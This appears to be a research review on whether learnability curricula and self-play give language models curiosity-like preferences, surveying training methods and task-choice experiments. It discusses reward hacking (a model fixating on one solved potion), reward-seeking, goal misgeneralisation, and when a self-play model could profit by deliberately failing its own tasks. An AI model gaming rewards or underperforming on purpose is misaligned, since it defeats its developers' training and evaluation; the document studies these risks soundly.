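Metacognition is intrinsic when the agent does it itself and extrinsic when a mechanism outside the agent does it. Because people program every agent, Liu and van der Schaar clarify in a footnote that the distinction depends on who makes the decisions during learning.

Liu and van der Schaar describe STaR, an early method that trains a model on its own successful solutions, as largely extrinsic because an outside procedure orders the tasks and the model doesn't monitor its own progress. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and proposes its own next tasks, so its knowledge and planning are intrinsic, but the way it learns a new skill is fixed. Voyager outperformed an expert-designed curriculum, but Liu and van der Schaar call the overall evidence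 for intrinsic metacognition preliminary and ask for systematic comparisons.

LILO and PAC are extrinsic by this test, because Liu and van der Schaar count fixed task pools and task-selection formulas as extrinsic mechanisms. IAC is harder to classify. A program on the robot chose its next action, which counts as intrinsic. But Liu and van der Schaar also object that extrinsic mechanisms are usually fixed and can't adapt as the learner changes, and IAC's formula was fixed too. PAC did worse than random choice when its measurement period was too short or too long, and only its engineers could notice this and reset it. The AIBO was like the pipelines in this respect, because it had no way to adjust its smoothing.

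The test also can't show who is in control until we decide what counts as part of the agent, which is the point in dispute. Liu and van der Schaar say that an agent's behaviour depends mainly on its language model's parameters and on the program code around the model. A selector is also code around the model, although it runs only during training. If we count it as part of the agent, LILO's choice of problems is intrinsic; otherwise it is extrinsic.

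Liu and van der Schaar do not want agents to have full control of their learning, because such agents might get stuck in unproductive loops or develop in ways that conflict with human values. One arrangement they suggest is for people to set the objectives and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. Engineers might therefore have good reason to keep control of the criterion themselves, whatever this implies about curiosity.

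### Comparing both with human curiosity

IAC is a modest standard for curiosity. Ady and colleagues surveyed research on specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, and identified five of its properties. They group learning-progress methods such as IAC with other intrinsic rewards, which they think match human curiosity poorly.

Directedness means that a curious person recognises something they don't know and then acts to find it out. In Ady and colleagues' example, a reader of a detective story comes across an odd splash of dark fluid on a wall and wants to know how it got there. LILO and IAC don't represent questions of this kind. LILO's score records that the model solves a problem half the time, but not what knowledge the model is missing. Absolute Zero's proposer does write questions. In a deduction task, the question is what a program will output. But Python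 computes the answer before the solver starts, and the proposer's reward doesn't depend on learning it.

Cessation when satisfied means that curiosity ends as soon as the answer arrives. A reader who has learned who threw the soup doesn't want to read that page again, whereas an animal will keep pressing a lever that delivers food. The pull in IAC and LILO fades gradually, because a skill takes many attempts to master. This is closer to the feeling of completely understanding a topic, which other researchers call knowledge satiation and which Ady and colleagues distinguish from satisfaction.

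Voluntary exposure is a preference for situations that will make one curious, as when people buy mystery novels. According to Ady and colleagues, a machine with this property should be able to decide how to act and show preferences among its choices. IAC partly qualifies, because the AIBO moved toward activities where it expected to learn. A model trained with LILO receives its problems from the selector and has no choices to make. Absolute Zero's proposer decides what task to write but not whether to write one.

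Transience means that distraction ends an episode of curiosity. In one study that Ady and colleagues review, people who had failed to solve a puzzle were more willing to work to see the solution right away than 24 hours later. Transience does little to distinguish the systems discussed here. LILO discards every score after each step, but it has no attention that could be distracted.

Coherent long-term learning means that curiosity tends to build on what the learner already knows. Ady and colleagues link this to individual interest, a lasting tendency to return to a subject, which combines stored knowledge of the subject with stored value for it. MAGELLAN has something like the stored knowledge, because its predictor places related goals close together, so improvement on one raises the estimates for its neighbours. But it values a goal by the recent change in predicted success, which disappears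 once the agent masters the goal, whereas a tennis player's interest usually outlasts any particular improvement. The AIBO also lacked this property, since it lost interest in each activity once it had learned to predict it.

Ady and colleagues built a simple grid-world agent with three of the five properties. They wrote rules by hand for the harder parts, including how the agent recognises what it doesn't know. Neither the robots nor the training pipelines have a mechanism for recognising what they don't know.

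### A separate selector

Replacing the model with a different one halfway through training would show how closely a selector is tied to one learner. LILO would work just as well, because it measures every problem again at each step and stores nothing from earlier steps. PAC's estimates would be off for about 16 steps, until its record of the old model ran out. The AIBO's program would make poor predictions for much longer in another robot's body, because its regions, predictors and error lists all came from the first robot's experience.

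This supports comparing the pipeline to a school. LILO fits that comparison too, since it tests the learner's current ability without tracking its progress. PAC and OMNI are more like the curious robots because they follow one learner over time and respond to its progress. Each full training loop does part of what IAC did, but PAC uses a fixed set of activities and OMNI relies on an outside judge. In all of these methods, the selection signal affects the learner only through the tasks it receives.

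### A learned self-predictor

MAGELLAN is the strongest case for calling the whole loop curious in the same sense as the robots. Its signal is learning progress, its predictor learns from the agent's own results, and the pull toward each goal fades as the agent masters it. Desvaux and colleagues credit it with both monitoring and control, the two core functions of metacognition. Gaven and colleagues describe the selector as part of the agent.

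The second copy of the language model makes this look more like self-knowledge than it is. The acting copy never receives the predictions, which go only to the rule that chooses its goals. Gaven and colleagues separated the two sets of parameters because this made training more stable. The AIBO's predictors had no access to the progress estimates either. So if the AIBO was curious, there is little reason to deny that MAGELLAN's loop was, at least while it ran.

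In METIS, the model rates its own practice problems, so the same parameters do the monitoring and the solving. But the model gives these ratings because it is instructed to, and they concern present variability rather than progress. None of the methods discussed so far has the model being trained predict its own learning progress.

### A proposer that shares the solver's weights

The comparison with a school fits Absolute Zero least well, because the model being trained also writes its own tasks. The same parameters propose and solve the tasks, so each reward for proposing a suitable task also changes the solver, and there is no separate task selector to discard after training. Of the designs in the table, Absolute Zero's could most directly make a preference for learnable tasks part of the model.

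However, the reward favours difficulty rather than learning. If the solver improves at a kind of task, the proposer gets less reward for writing more tasks of that kind. The proposer is like someone paid to set hard quizzes, who might not want to know the answers or care whether anyone learns from them. The loop has a different drive from the AIBO's by Oudeyer and colleagues' definition, because it keeps tasks difficult and doesn't measure progress.

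Researchers could bring the training pipeline closer to the curious robots with a small change: rewarding the proposer for the solver's measured improvement, as SOAR does, but having a single model play both roles. The reward would then track change in the solver's performance, the range of tasks would be open, and the same parameters would write the tasks and learn from them. The model would still write tasks on request, whereas the AIBO's program explored without being asked.

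## Can training on learnable problems make a model seek them?

Training could give a model a tendency to pick tasks it can learn from, either by strengthening that tendency directly or as a side effect of strengthening something else. When a separate program picks the problems, direct strengthening is mathematically impossible, but the tendency could still appear as a side effect.

### What the update reinforces

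Suppose a selector gives each problem x a weight w(x). In LILO the weight is 1 for the problems it keeps and 0 for the rest, but it could also be a score such as p(1−p). At each step the training program tries to raise

J = sum over problems of w(x) × p(x)

where p(x) is the model's success rate on x. It does so by moving the parameters along

gradient = sum over problems of w(x) × average over rollouts of [ r(y) × ∇ log π(y|x) ]

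Every ∇ log π term concerns the text of a solution to a problem already in the prompt. The model never chooses the problem x, so no term raises or lowers the probability of choosing it, and no reward depends on which problem the model gets. GRPO also subtracts the average reward on each problem, so its advantages don't show whether the model did better on one problem than another. The selector only makes some updates to the model's solutions larger and others smaller.

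Each problem's weight w depends on the model's success rate p on that problem, but the training program treats the weight as a constant. With w = p(1−p), small steps along the weighted gradient climb p²/2 − p³/3, which rises all the way to p = 1, so ordinary curricula don't push the model to keep problems learnable. If the program also took account of how its updates change the weights, it would climb p × p(1−p), which peaks at p = 2/3. The updates would then make the model worse at any problem it solved more than two-thirds of the time, which would keep its problems learnable.

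This argument assumes that an answer gets credit only for rewards from the same training step. A model's answers affect which problems it sees later, since a problem it solves half the time keeps coming back, but rewards from later batches don't reinforce the earlier answers. A method that assigned credit across many steps could reward a model for influencing which problems it trains on.

The argument also covers only what the reward strengthens directly. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters, so an update to its solutions also shifts what it does when someone offers it a choice of tasks. For a small step of size η on a solution y with advantage A, the log-probability of picking task c under some other prompt z changes by about

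η × A × ∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(c|z)

This product need not be zero, and the curriculum does not determine its sign. Only experiments can show whether such side effects add up to a preference for learnable problems.

### Does a model pursue its reward?

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not the optimization target, a claim that *Two notions of a goal* also discusses. In policy-gradient training, reward scales an update after the model has acted. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and when a model solves an integral, that computation is probably about integrals rather than reward. On Turner's account, a model can therefore receive a lot of reward in training without reward ever becoming one of its goals.

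Critics reply that training keeps moving a model toward higher reward. They argue that if the model understands its situation well enough, a rule such as "do whatever will earn reward" earns more reward than "do the task" wherever the two differ, so training should come to favour it. Turner has since conceded part of this argument, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and the updates can strengthen their existing reasoning about it. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to turn a model into a reward-seeker on its own.

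Neither Turner's account nor the critics' predicts that training on learnable problems will make a model seek problems of medium difficulty. If Turner is right, training on problems selected by something outside the model strengthens the steps that solve problems. If the critics are right, it may produce a model that seeks to have a checker mark its answers correct. Given a choice, that model would pick problems it always solves, because a problem it solves half the time earns half as much reward on average.

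*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric that shapes a learner through feedback from the target states that the learner acts to bring about. The two can differ in an agent whose training has ended, because it still acts but feedback no longer shapes it. In LILO, the model's success metric is correctness, not learnability. But the essay notes that people are born with very few target states (suckling is one) and learn the rest from feedback. Feedback can therefore create lasting aims, so the side effects of this training deserve a closer look.

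### Agents that learned a different goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

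In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had come to pursue keys, which were only a means to its reward.

Langosco and colleagues say that a substitute goal can form only if it is correlated with the reward during training. Collecting keys met this condition, and the agent practised it. When an outside selector picks the problems, the model never practises choosing them, so it has no habit of seeking learnable problems that the reward could strengthen.

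An agent can prefer one thing to another even if it never had to choose between them in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences more systematically. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them again with a different object. Afterwards, they tested each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. The agents' training had never specified what to do with two objects.

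The researchers used some of an agent's choices to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, where guessing would be right about half the time. The preferences depended more on shape than colour, and those from the first stage often persisted through the second. So practice with one goal at a time can leave an agent with stable preferences.

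These agents were small networks that processed images, so extending the result to language models is a conjecture. Brown and Young cite several studies in which further training on new objectives led frontier AI systems to behave in unexpected and often concerning ways. Even if the result extends, the model may not come to prefer learnable problems. The maze agents preferred objects that looked like the ones they had trained on. Learnability depends on the model's current ability, so it isn't visible in the same way, and a problem that is learnable early in training may be easy later. The problems LILO selects are mathematics questions with checkable answers throughout training, so a preference for questions of that type seems more likely.

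The choice of training levels can also affect which goal an agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents trained on random levels of simple grid worlds learned wrong goals. Methods that favour levels with high regret, where the agent performs far below the best possible, were more robust. Selecting levels by learnability could instead make agents less robust. For example, an agent that always runs past a coin that has been moved from its usual place has a success rate of 0 on the levels that could correct it, so a learnability filter would drop those levels even though their regret would be high.

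A preference for learnable problems counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the model pursues it instead of the intended goal. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which applies to any kind of machine learning, requires that the model be able to pursue the intended goal but behave as if it had another. A model that dropped a user's request to work on something it could learn from would meet this definition, but one that finished the request before choosing a learnable problem would not.

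### The proposer's habit

In self-play, writing a task is an action that earns reward. Absolute Zero rewards its proposer for tasks that the solver usually fails but sometimes solves, so the update directly makes the model more likely to write such tasks when the proposer's prompt asks for a new one. Whether this tendency spreads to other prompts depends on the same kind of gradient product as before, with a proposed task in place of a solution.

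In this system, coding practice raised mathematics scores by more than 10 points in both 7-billion-parameter models. Zhao and colleagues report an average gain of only 0.65 points for models trained on coding problems collected by people. So skills carry over between domains, but a preference for certain tasks might not.

Chae and colleagues found that self-play also changed about 54.3 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed fewer, and training by imitation changed more. Changes this widespread could have many side effects, but it isn't clear from the count which behaviours changed.

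A direct test would be fairly easy because the comparison models already exist. Chae and colleagues trained one version in which only the solver role received updates, and *CompassPlay* included a control run with no reward for proposing. Researchers could offer these models and fully trained ones the same choice of tasks, without the proposer's prompt. If only the fully trained models favoured tasks that they solve some of the time, the preference they learned as proposers would have carried over to choosing tasks.

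### Could unreliable solving pay?

In Absolute Zero, the same model proposes tasks and solves them, and the proposer gets more reward when the solver fails. It might seem that the model could do well by solving its own tasks inconsistently.

Zhao and colleagues write their overall objective as the proposer's reward plus the solver's reward multiplied by an adjustable weight λ. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one in the right format, so a solver that always uses the right format averages 1.5p − 0.5. Leaving aside tasks on which every attempt fails, the proposer averages 1 − p. If the training program credited every action with the combined reward, the model would be maximising

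(1 − p) + λ × (1.5p − 0.5)

Raising p by some amount changes this total by 1.5λ − 1 times that amount. If λ is below 2/3, the model would gain by failing more often, until it failed every attempt and the proposer's reward disappeared. If λ = 1, it would gain by solving more.

The actual algorithm compares each response only with others in the same role and on the same type of task, so it doesn't pool credit in this way. A deliberately wrong solution scores below a correct one, and the update makes it less likely. Any benefit from the wrong solution is credited only to the proposal. The model can still get more reward as a proposer by writing tasks on which it is unreliable anyway, such as programs whose output it can only guess.

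This protection comes from how the algorithm assigns credit, so a different algorithm could remove it. ESMA, which trains a model to report what it knows, scores altered copies of the whole model by their total reward. Under such a method, a copy that failed on purpose could earn more total reward than one that didn't if λ were small.

### Learning to judge without learning to choose

METIS comes closer to teaching a model about learnability, because the model being trained predicts how much its own results will vary. But an accurate prediction earns the same reward whether the variance is 0 or 0.25, so the model learns to recognise learnable problems without being rewarded for preferring them.

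In one METIS experiment, practising learnable problems was not enough to teach the model to recognise them. Zheng and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions but kept training the model on the problems it rated most learnable. Its predictions bunched together and stopped following changes in its ability.

Zheng and colleagues interpret their comparison with a separate copy of the model as a sign that solving may still help judging through the shared parameters. They leave open whether the learned judgment transfers to other tasks and domains.

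An agent's behaviour can also differ from what its own value estimates favour. The coin-collecting agent had a critic, which estimated how much reward to expect from each situation and guided the agent's training. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. But the agent had learned to move right, and when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, it ran straight through all 114 times it got there.

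### What novelty bonuses and medium difficulty might leave behind

A novelty bonus rewards unusual answers to assigned problems, so it could make a model habitually give them. Langosco and colleagues expect substitute goals to be easier to learn than the intended one. Odd phrasing is easier than a new line of reasoning, so the habit might be one of style. In the best-scoring version of CDE, the bonus ended before training did, and later updates may have gradually removed the habit. But the maze agents' early preferences often survived a second stage of training, so the habit might last.

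Steady practice at medium difficulty could teach a model persistence. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. It rechecks its work in four attempts and gets three of them right, but gets only one of the other four right. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure −0.5. The advantages add up to 1 for the attempts with rechecking and −1 for those without, so the update favours rechecking. If the problem were so easy or so hard that all eight attempts ended the same way, the update would favour neither.

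Absolute Zero's models seem to have become more persistent. Their answers grew longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues found the largest increase on tasks that ask for an input that produces a given output, where the model kept trying inputs until one matched. Chae and colleagues found that the model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty of the question, rather than writing more everywhere.

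Training of this kind doesn't teach a model when to stop, so persistence on an assigned problem can look like interest without being interest. An answer of "I can't solve this" gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. Its advantage is negative if any other attempt succeeds and zero if none does, so the update never reinforces it. The curious robots left activities they had stopped learning from. A model with that part of their drive would abandon a hopeless problem for something more learnable, but a learnability curriculum gives it no practice at doing so.

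## What do trained language models choose when the choice is theirs?

A model can practise thousands of learnable problems without showing whether it would ever pick one. To find out, researchers have to offer a finished model several tasks and record which one it takes. An interest-like disposition is a stable tendency to choose tasks because there is something to learn from them. Four findings together would be good evidence of one:

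- The model's choices follow what it can learn, and not just difficulty. Offered a puzzle it is getting better at and a coin toss, it should pick the puzzle even if it gets both right half the time.
- The attraction fades with mastery. Once the puzzle is routine, the model moves on to something else it can learn.
- The preference survives changes in the wording, in the order of the options, and in the character that the prompt tells the model to play.
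- The preference holds at a cost. The model gives up some points or an easy success to act on it.

Mastery is hard to test because, once training ends, a model can learn only from the text in front of it or from notes it keeps. Researchers therefore have to give it feedback on its attempts and let it use what it learns. A test that only offers pairs of tasks doesn't give the model this chance to improve.

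### Six potions to learn

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, gave five language models a game that 175 people had already played. The player is an alchemist's apprentice with six potions to brew. On each turn, the player chooses a potion, picks ingredients in order, and sees whether the flask fills. Each potion has one fixed recipe that uses two or all four of the available ingredients. A random guess is right about 8 percent of the time (1 in 12) for a two-ingredient recipe and 4 percent (1 in 24) for a four-ingredient one. Some recipes share hidden parts, so solving one potion can help with another.

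The player first makes two compulsory attempts at each of six potions, then has 144 turns to attempt any potion, including the same one every time. A test follows, with four attempts at each of the six potions and at two new ones whose recipes the player can infer from the others. People earned nothing extra for learning recipes, and nobody had told them about the test.

Each model played 50 games of a text version. Before each turn, the prompt listed the rules, the potions and the results of all earlier turns. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Centaur is a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict people's choices. The table gives averages in percent, except for variety, which is the entropy of the choices. This entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and 1.79 for one who picks all six equally often.

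| Player | Correct, free play | Correct, surprise test | Correct, new potions | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Repeated last potion | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 15 | 61 | 54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 9 | 62 | 53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 4 | 93 | 93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 10 | 88 | 94 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 6 | 62 | 93 | 0.12 |
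| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 4 | 63 | 35 | 1.41 |

People varied a lot, but they tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in cycles. GPT-5 did far better than people in free play and far worse in the test. Its median test score was 17 percent, the score of a player who knows one recipe in six. Its median variety was 0, so in at least half its games it chose the same potion on all 144 turns. Molinaro and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, because the model exploits a known solution to get positive feedback. Qwen3 behaved similarly.

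Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated its choices just as often but without the same success. In every game it chose the first potion on the list most often, and its accuracy was about chance. Centaur switched more often than people did and learned little.

These models all had several recipes left to learn and a record of their own failures to work from, so their choices did not follow what they could learn. Gemini, the exception, tried all the potions, learned nearly every recipe, and repeated choices as often as people did. In the paper's example game, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so random choice would pick one of these harder potions 67 percent of the time. Neither Gemini nor the human players avoided them.

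Gemini's choices are still ambiguous. Every potion in the game has a recipe the player can find, so the game has no equivalent of the coin toss. A player who wants to complete a set would also behave much like one who seeks progress. An earlier analysis of the same human players concluded that learning progress drives their choices, but Molinaro and colleagues did not fit a learning-progress model to the language models' choices.

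### Reasoning, personas and other wording

Molinaro and colleagues then tried to shift these patterns by telling three of the models to reason in up to 100 words before each choice. GPT-5 explored even less, choosing the same potion as before on 98 percent of turns, although its test score rose to 32 percent. Qwen3 repeated itself less (69 percent) and doubled its test score to 38 percent. Gemini learned all six recipes in every game and then cycled through them in a fixed order, about 4.4 times per game compared with 2.0 for people. The cycling seems to reflect thoroughness more than interest, since Gemini had nothing left to learn about the recipes by then.

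A few sentences in the prompt cast the model as a university student taking part for course credit. They made little difference to GPT-5 or Qwen3 but changed Gemini's behavior a lot, making it cycle through the potions about ten times per game.

One other version replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and another replaced them with invented words. GPT-5 repeated its choice 99 percent of the time in both. Claude solved far more in the acrobatics version (45 percent in free play) but hardly varied its choices. Gemini's variety fell from 1.51 to 1.02 in that version. So the fixation on one goal persisted across rewordings more than Gemini's variety did.

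The text format might have caused the models' narrow choices, so the researchers had GPT-5.4, a later model that can operate a web browser, play through the same kind of web page as the human players. It repeated its previous potion on 84 percent of turns, was right 27 percent of the time in free play, and scored 18 percent on the test. It often kept choosing the same potion and ingredients whether or not they worked. Reading a web page adds difficulties of its own, but the narrow choices don't depend on the text format. Molinaro and colleagues caution that newer models may behave differently.

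They also ran a second game, which shows why sticking with a choice despite losses is weak evidence of interest by itself. The player fills a net with one kind of sea animal and loses the catch by switching to another kind. The offers change, so switching is sometimes the better choice. People stay with their first choice too long. GPT-5 stayed even longer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 games and switched only once in each of the others. Claude gave up a lot to keep its first goal, but surely not out of interest in the animal, and such persistence may just be inertia.

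### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten developers choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Unlike a stated preference, the choice therefore had consequences. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as 20 items or 40. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals, and the creative ones were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. Each model made 900 such choices.

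A model might pick the shorter list just to write less, so the researchers compared tedious and creative tasks at equal output length. A model's tedium aversion is how much more often it chose the short version of tedious tasks than of creative ones. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, tedium aversion rose with a general measure of capability (correlation 0.83). Among nine that don't reason first, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

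A curious learner would avoid tasks that teach it nothing and seek out ones that teach it something. Tedium aversion resembles the first half of that behavior, since there is nothing to learn from the eightieth Roman numeral. But there is also nothing to learn from the eightieth crossword clue without feedback on the first seventy-nine. Both options in each trial were the same kind of task, so the model could choose to do less of it but could not choose a more instructive one.

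A second experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, nine of them from the question-and-answer site Quora. To build the tenth, "leisure", the researchers asked models to write about anything they wanted, then had a language model invent questions that would elicit similar text. Nearly every model chose the leisure questions most, often by hundreds of points on the Elo scale used in chess. Explanations of concepts and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, which means a model would pick the top category over the bottom one about 97 percent of the time.

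Wang and colleagues call this leisure-seeking. By construction, the answer to a leisure question resembles what models write without a prompt. A learner seeking progress would instead choose text it could not yet produce well.

The 20 models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet they ranked the ten categories similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. If each model had chosen what it could learn from, models of such different ability should have chosen differently, so they seem to have responded to the type of question instead.

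The order of the tasks also influenced many of the models. In a third experiment, with tasks from 44 occupations, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by 964 Elo points, or odds of about 257 to 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639. The average bias on these tasks was 417 points for models that never reason before answering and about 101 for the others. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the bias separately, so the reported preferences do not include it. But a researcher who always put the learnable task first could easily mistake a bias towards the first task for curiosity.

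These choices had consequences, but the models gave nothing up by making them. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier study by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) in which models played a game for points. Reaching the maximum score brought a penalty, such as shutdown, so a model had to give up points to avoid it. A similar design could test how many points a model would give up for a task it can learn from.

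According to Wang and colleagues, three of Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models also report choices between tasks, across five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. Difficulty is the closest of these to interest, but a preference for hard tasks could mean that a model seeks progress, likes long answers, or is drawn to problems it will never solve.

### Motivation that a prompt can change

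In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do many tasks. The ratings were stable when repeated. Coding tasks scored high and repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion, scored low. In separate conversations, each model then had to choose one of two tasks and do it. The ratings were somewhat related to these choices. When a model made the same choice twice, the chosen task was rated 12 points higher on average than the other.

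Overall motivation was also higher for tasks on which a model reported more mastery and less fear, even after allowing for its separate ratings of interest, challenge and value. This result compares different tasks rather than following one task while a model learns it, but it gives no support to the idea that mastery makes a task less attractive.

Adding a sentence before a task changed how often models chose it. They picked a task more often if the prompt promised a 1,000-dollar reward for it or threatened a punishment. They strongly avoided a task if the prompt said that it was too hard for them and that effort would make no real difference. This avoidance is consistent with seeking learning progress, since a learner that does so should also avoid tasks on which it cannot improve. The effect of the promised money is harder to explain this way, because the model would never receive it and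 the task was unchanged.

### Thirty hours without an assignment

These experiments are all too short for a model to develop a pursuit. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI agents alone on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned goal. Each agent was a language model connected to a program that let it move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program restored the island and cleared the agent's conversation but kept its notes. Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue.

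The 13 main runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The agents climbed hills, built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and drew figures on the ground. Some ran experiments. One agent found that a block thrown in mid-jump went unusually high, measured how much higher it went than blocks thrown from the ground, and checked that a block thrown on the way down went less high. Six agents discovered the mid-jump throw, which the designers had not known their simulator allowed.

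They did learn from this. Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 experienced agents and 13 newcomers the same one-hour assignments. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the newcomers. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, and the newcomers got 3.5. The groups did about equally well on a third task, building the tallest single tower. Both groups used the same model parameters, so the experience was entirely in the notes. When the researchers deleted one agent's notes on how to make new cubes by throwing the rock, it went from six towers to two.

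With no assignment, these agents found something to learn and retained it after the conversation was gone, which most models failed to do in the alchemy game. It is less clear that they chose activities in order to learn. One agent drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, picking a shape missing from its list of earlier drawings, and never stood on a raised platform, although the other twelve agents had recorded how to reach one. A rule such as "do something not on the list" would produce this behavior. The agent that tested mid-jump throws spent roughly its last fifteen hours laying patterns, a different one each hour. It may have run out of things to discover or settled into a routine, and there is no measurement of what remained to be learned that would show which.

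The instructions are another difficulty, because a file that the agent read at the start of every session contained the words "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and described it as loving to explore and learn new things. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without this file and with a shorter system prompt, but the agents in the learning tests had all read it. Those agents ran real experiments and learned from them, but they could have done so by following the description of a curious character. In that case, the experiments would show that the model knows how curious people behave and can act that way competently, not that it tends to be curious in any setting. The agents also risked nothing on the island, because they had no score to lose.

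### Questions that sound curious

Language models might show curiosity in ordinary conversation. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of chats. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it looked for explanations, assumptions or alternatives ("What else might explain this?"), but not if it settled a document's format or asked whether to continue. Between 17 and 28 percent of the questions met this definition. A language model did the sorting, and people agreed with it on 92 percent of a checked sample.

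Borah and colleagues use "curiosity" only for this observable behaviour and make no claim about inner states. The label also depends on what a question might do for the user. A tutor who asks "What assumptions are you making?" often knows the answer. To link such questions to learning, a researcher would have to vary whether the model already had the information and see whether it stopped asking. The study could not do this because its data come from existing chats with older models, and people wrote the assistant's part in one of the four collections. In a small trial, explicit instructions also led models to ask more of these questions, so the rate depends partly on the prompt.

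### Where such choices could come from

People often write about how dull data entry is and how absorbing a puzzle can be. A model trained to predict that writing could avoid Roman numerals without any tendency to seek out learning. This would explain why models avoid tedious tasks and why different models have similar tastes. It would perhaps also explain the free writing, where Wang and colleagues' labelling model described 336 of 400 essays as "contemplative". But results from the alchemy game suggest this explanation is incomplete. Centaur was trained to imitate people in experiments, and its choices still differed from theirs. All five models were further from the nearest human player than people were from one another. Models may have learned what people say about their interests without learning how people pursue them. A comparison with models trained only to imitate text would help,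 but Wang and colleagues had no access to such versions.

Assistant training is a better explanation for GPT-5's single potion, since a model that seeks reward would pick whatever it can already solve. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, though. The prompt may also contribute, because it describes a game about creating potions and never mentions learning all the recipes.

Language models' aversion to tedious tasks could be left over from imitating human text. Wang and colleagues argue that it must have emerged without being trained, because developers reward models for doing dull work. But developers assign that work and almost never let the model choose a more interesting task instead, so the aversion could survive this training.

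### Twin models

All of these studies tested finished commercial or open models that differ in size, data and training method. Even if one of the models had met every criterion, we couldn't tell whether a learnability curriculum was responsible. Testing that requires training two copies of one starting model with the same algorithm, pool of problems and number of updates, but selecting problems by p(1−p) for one copy and at random for the other. A third copy could train by self-play with a reward for proposing learnable tasks.

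Afterwards, each twin would choose freely among tasks with invented rules, so that memories of human text are little help. It would see the results of its earlier attempts, as in the alchemy game. The menu needs tasks whose progress the researchers already know, which they can measure by giving other copies of the same twin a fixed number of compulsory attempts. The success rates below are invented to show what the menu has to separate:

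| Task | Success at first | Success after practice | Choice by success rate | Choice by medium difficulty | Choice by progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule the twin has mastered | 100% | 100% | Yes | No | No |
| A learnable rule | 50% | 95% | No | Yes, at first | Yes, until mastered |
| A coin flipped afresh each time | 50% | 50% | No | Yes | No |
| A rule too hard to learn | 0% | 0% | No | No | No |

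Once the twin has mastered the learnable rule, the researchers can add a new one and see whether it moves on.

Each success could earn one point. The mastered rule would then earn one point every turn, while the learnable rule would earn half a point on average at first and never more than one. Learning it brings no extra points later, so a model that only maximized points would stay with the mastered rule. Raising the points for the mastered rule until the twin stops choosing the learnable one would measure how strong its preference for the learnable rule is. Shuffling the order, renaming the rules and leaving words such as "curious" out of the prompt would control for position biases and personas.

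Curricula usually make a model somewhat better at its tasks, so a rule that one twin finds learnable may already be easy for the other. The researchers would therefore have to choose each twin's menu from its own success rates. A small model may also be unable to express a preference, just as the smallest METIS model could rarely rate a problem. Asking each twin directly which task it could get better at would distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of understanding.

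If one twin picked the learnable rule over the coin 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, about 200 choices from each would put the difference at two standard errors. But those choices would come from just two models. Runs that differ only in random seed can also end up with different habits, so the experiment needs several pairs of twins, and its sample size is the number of pairs.

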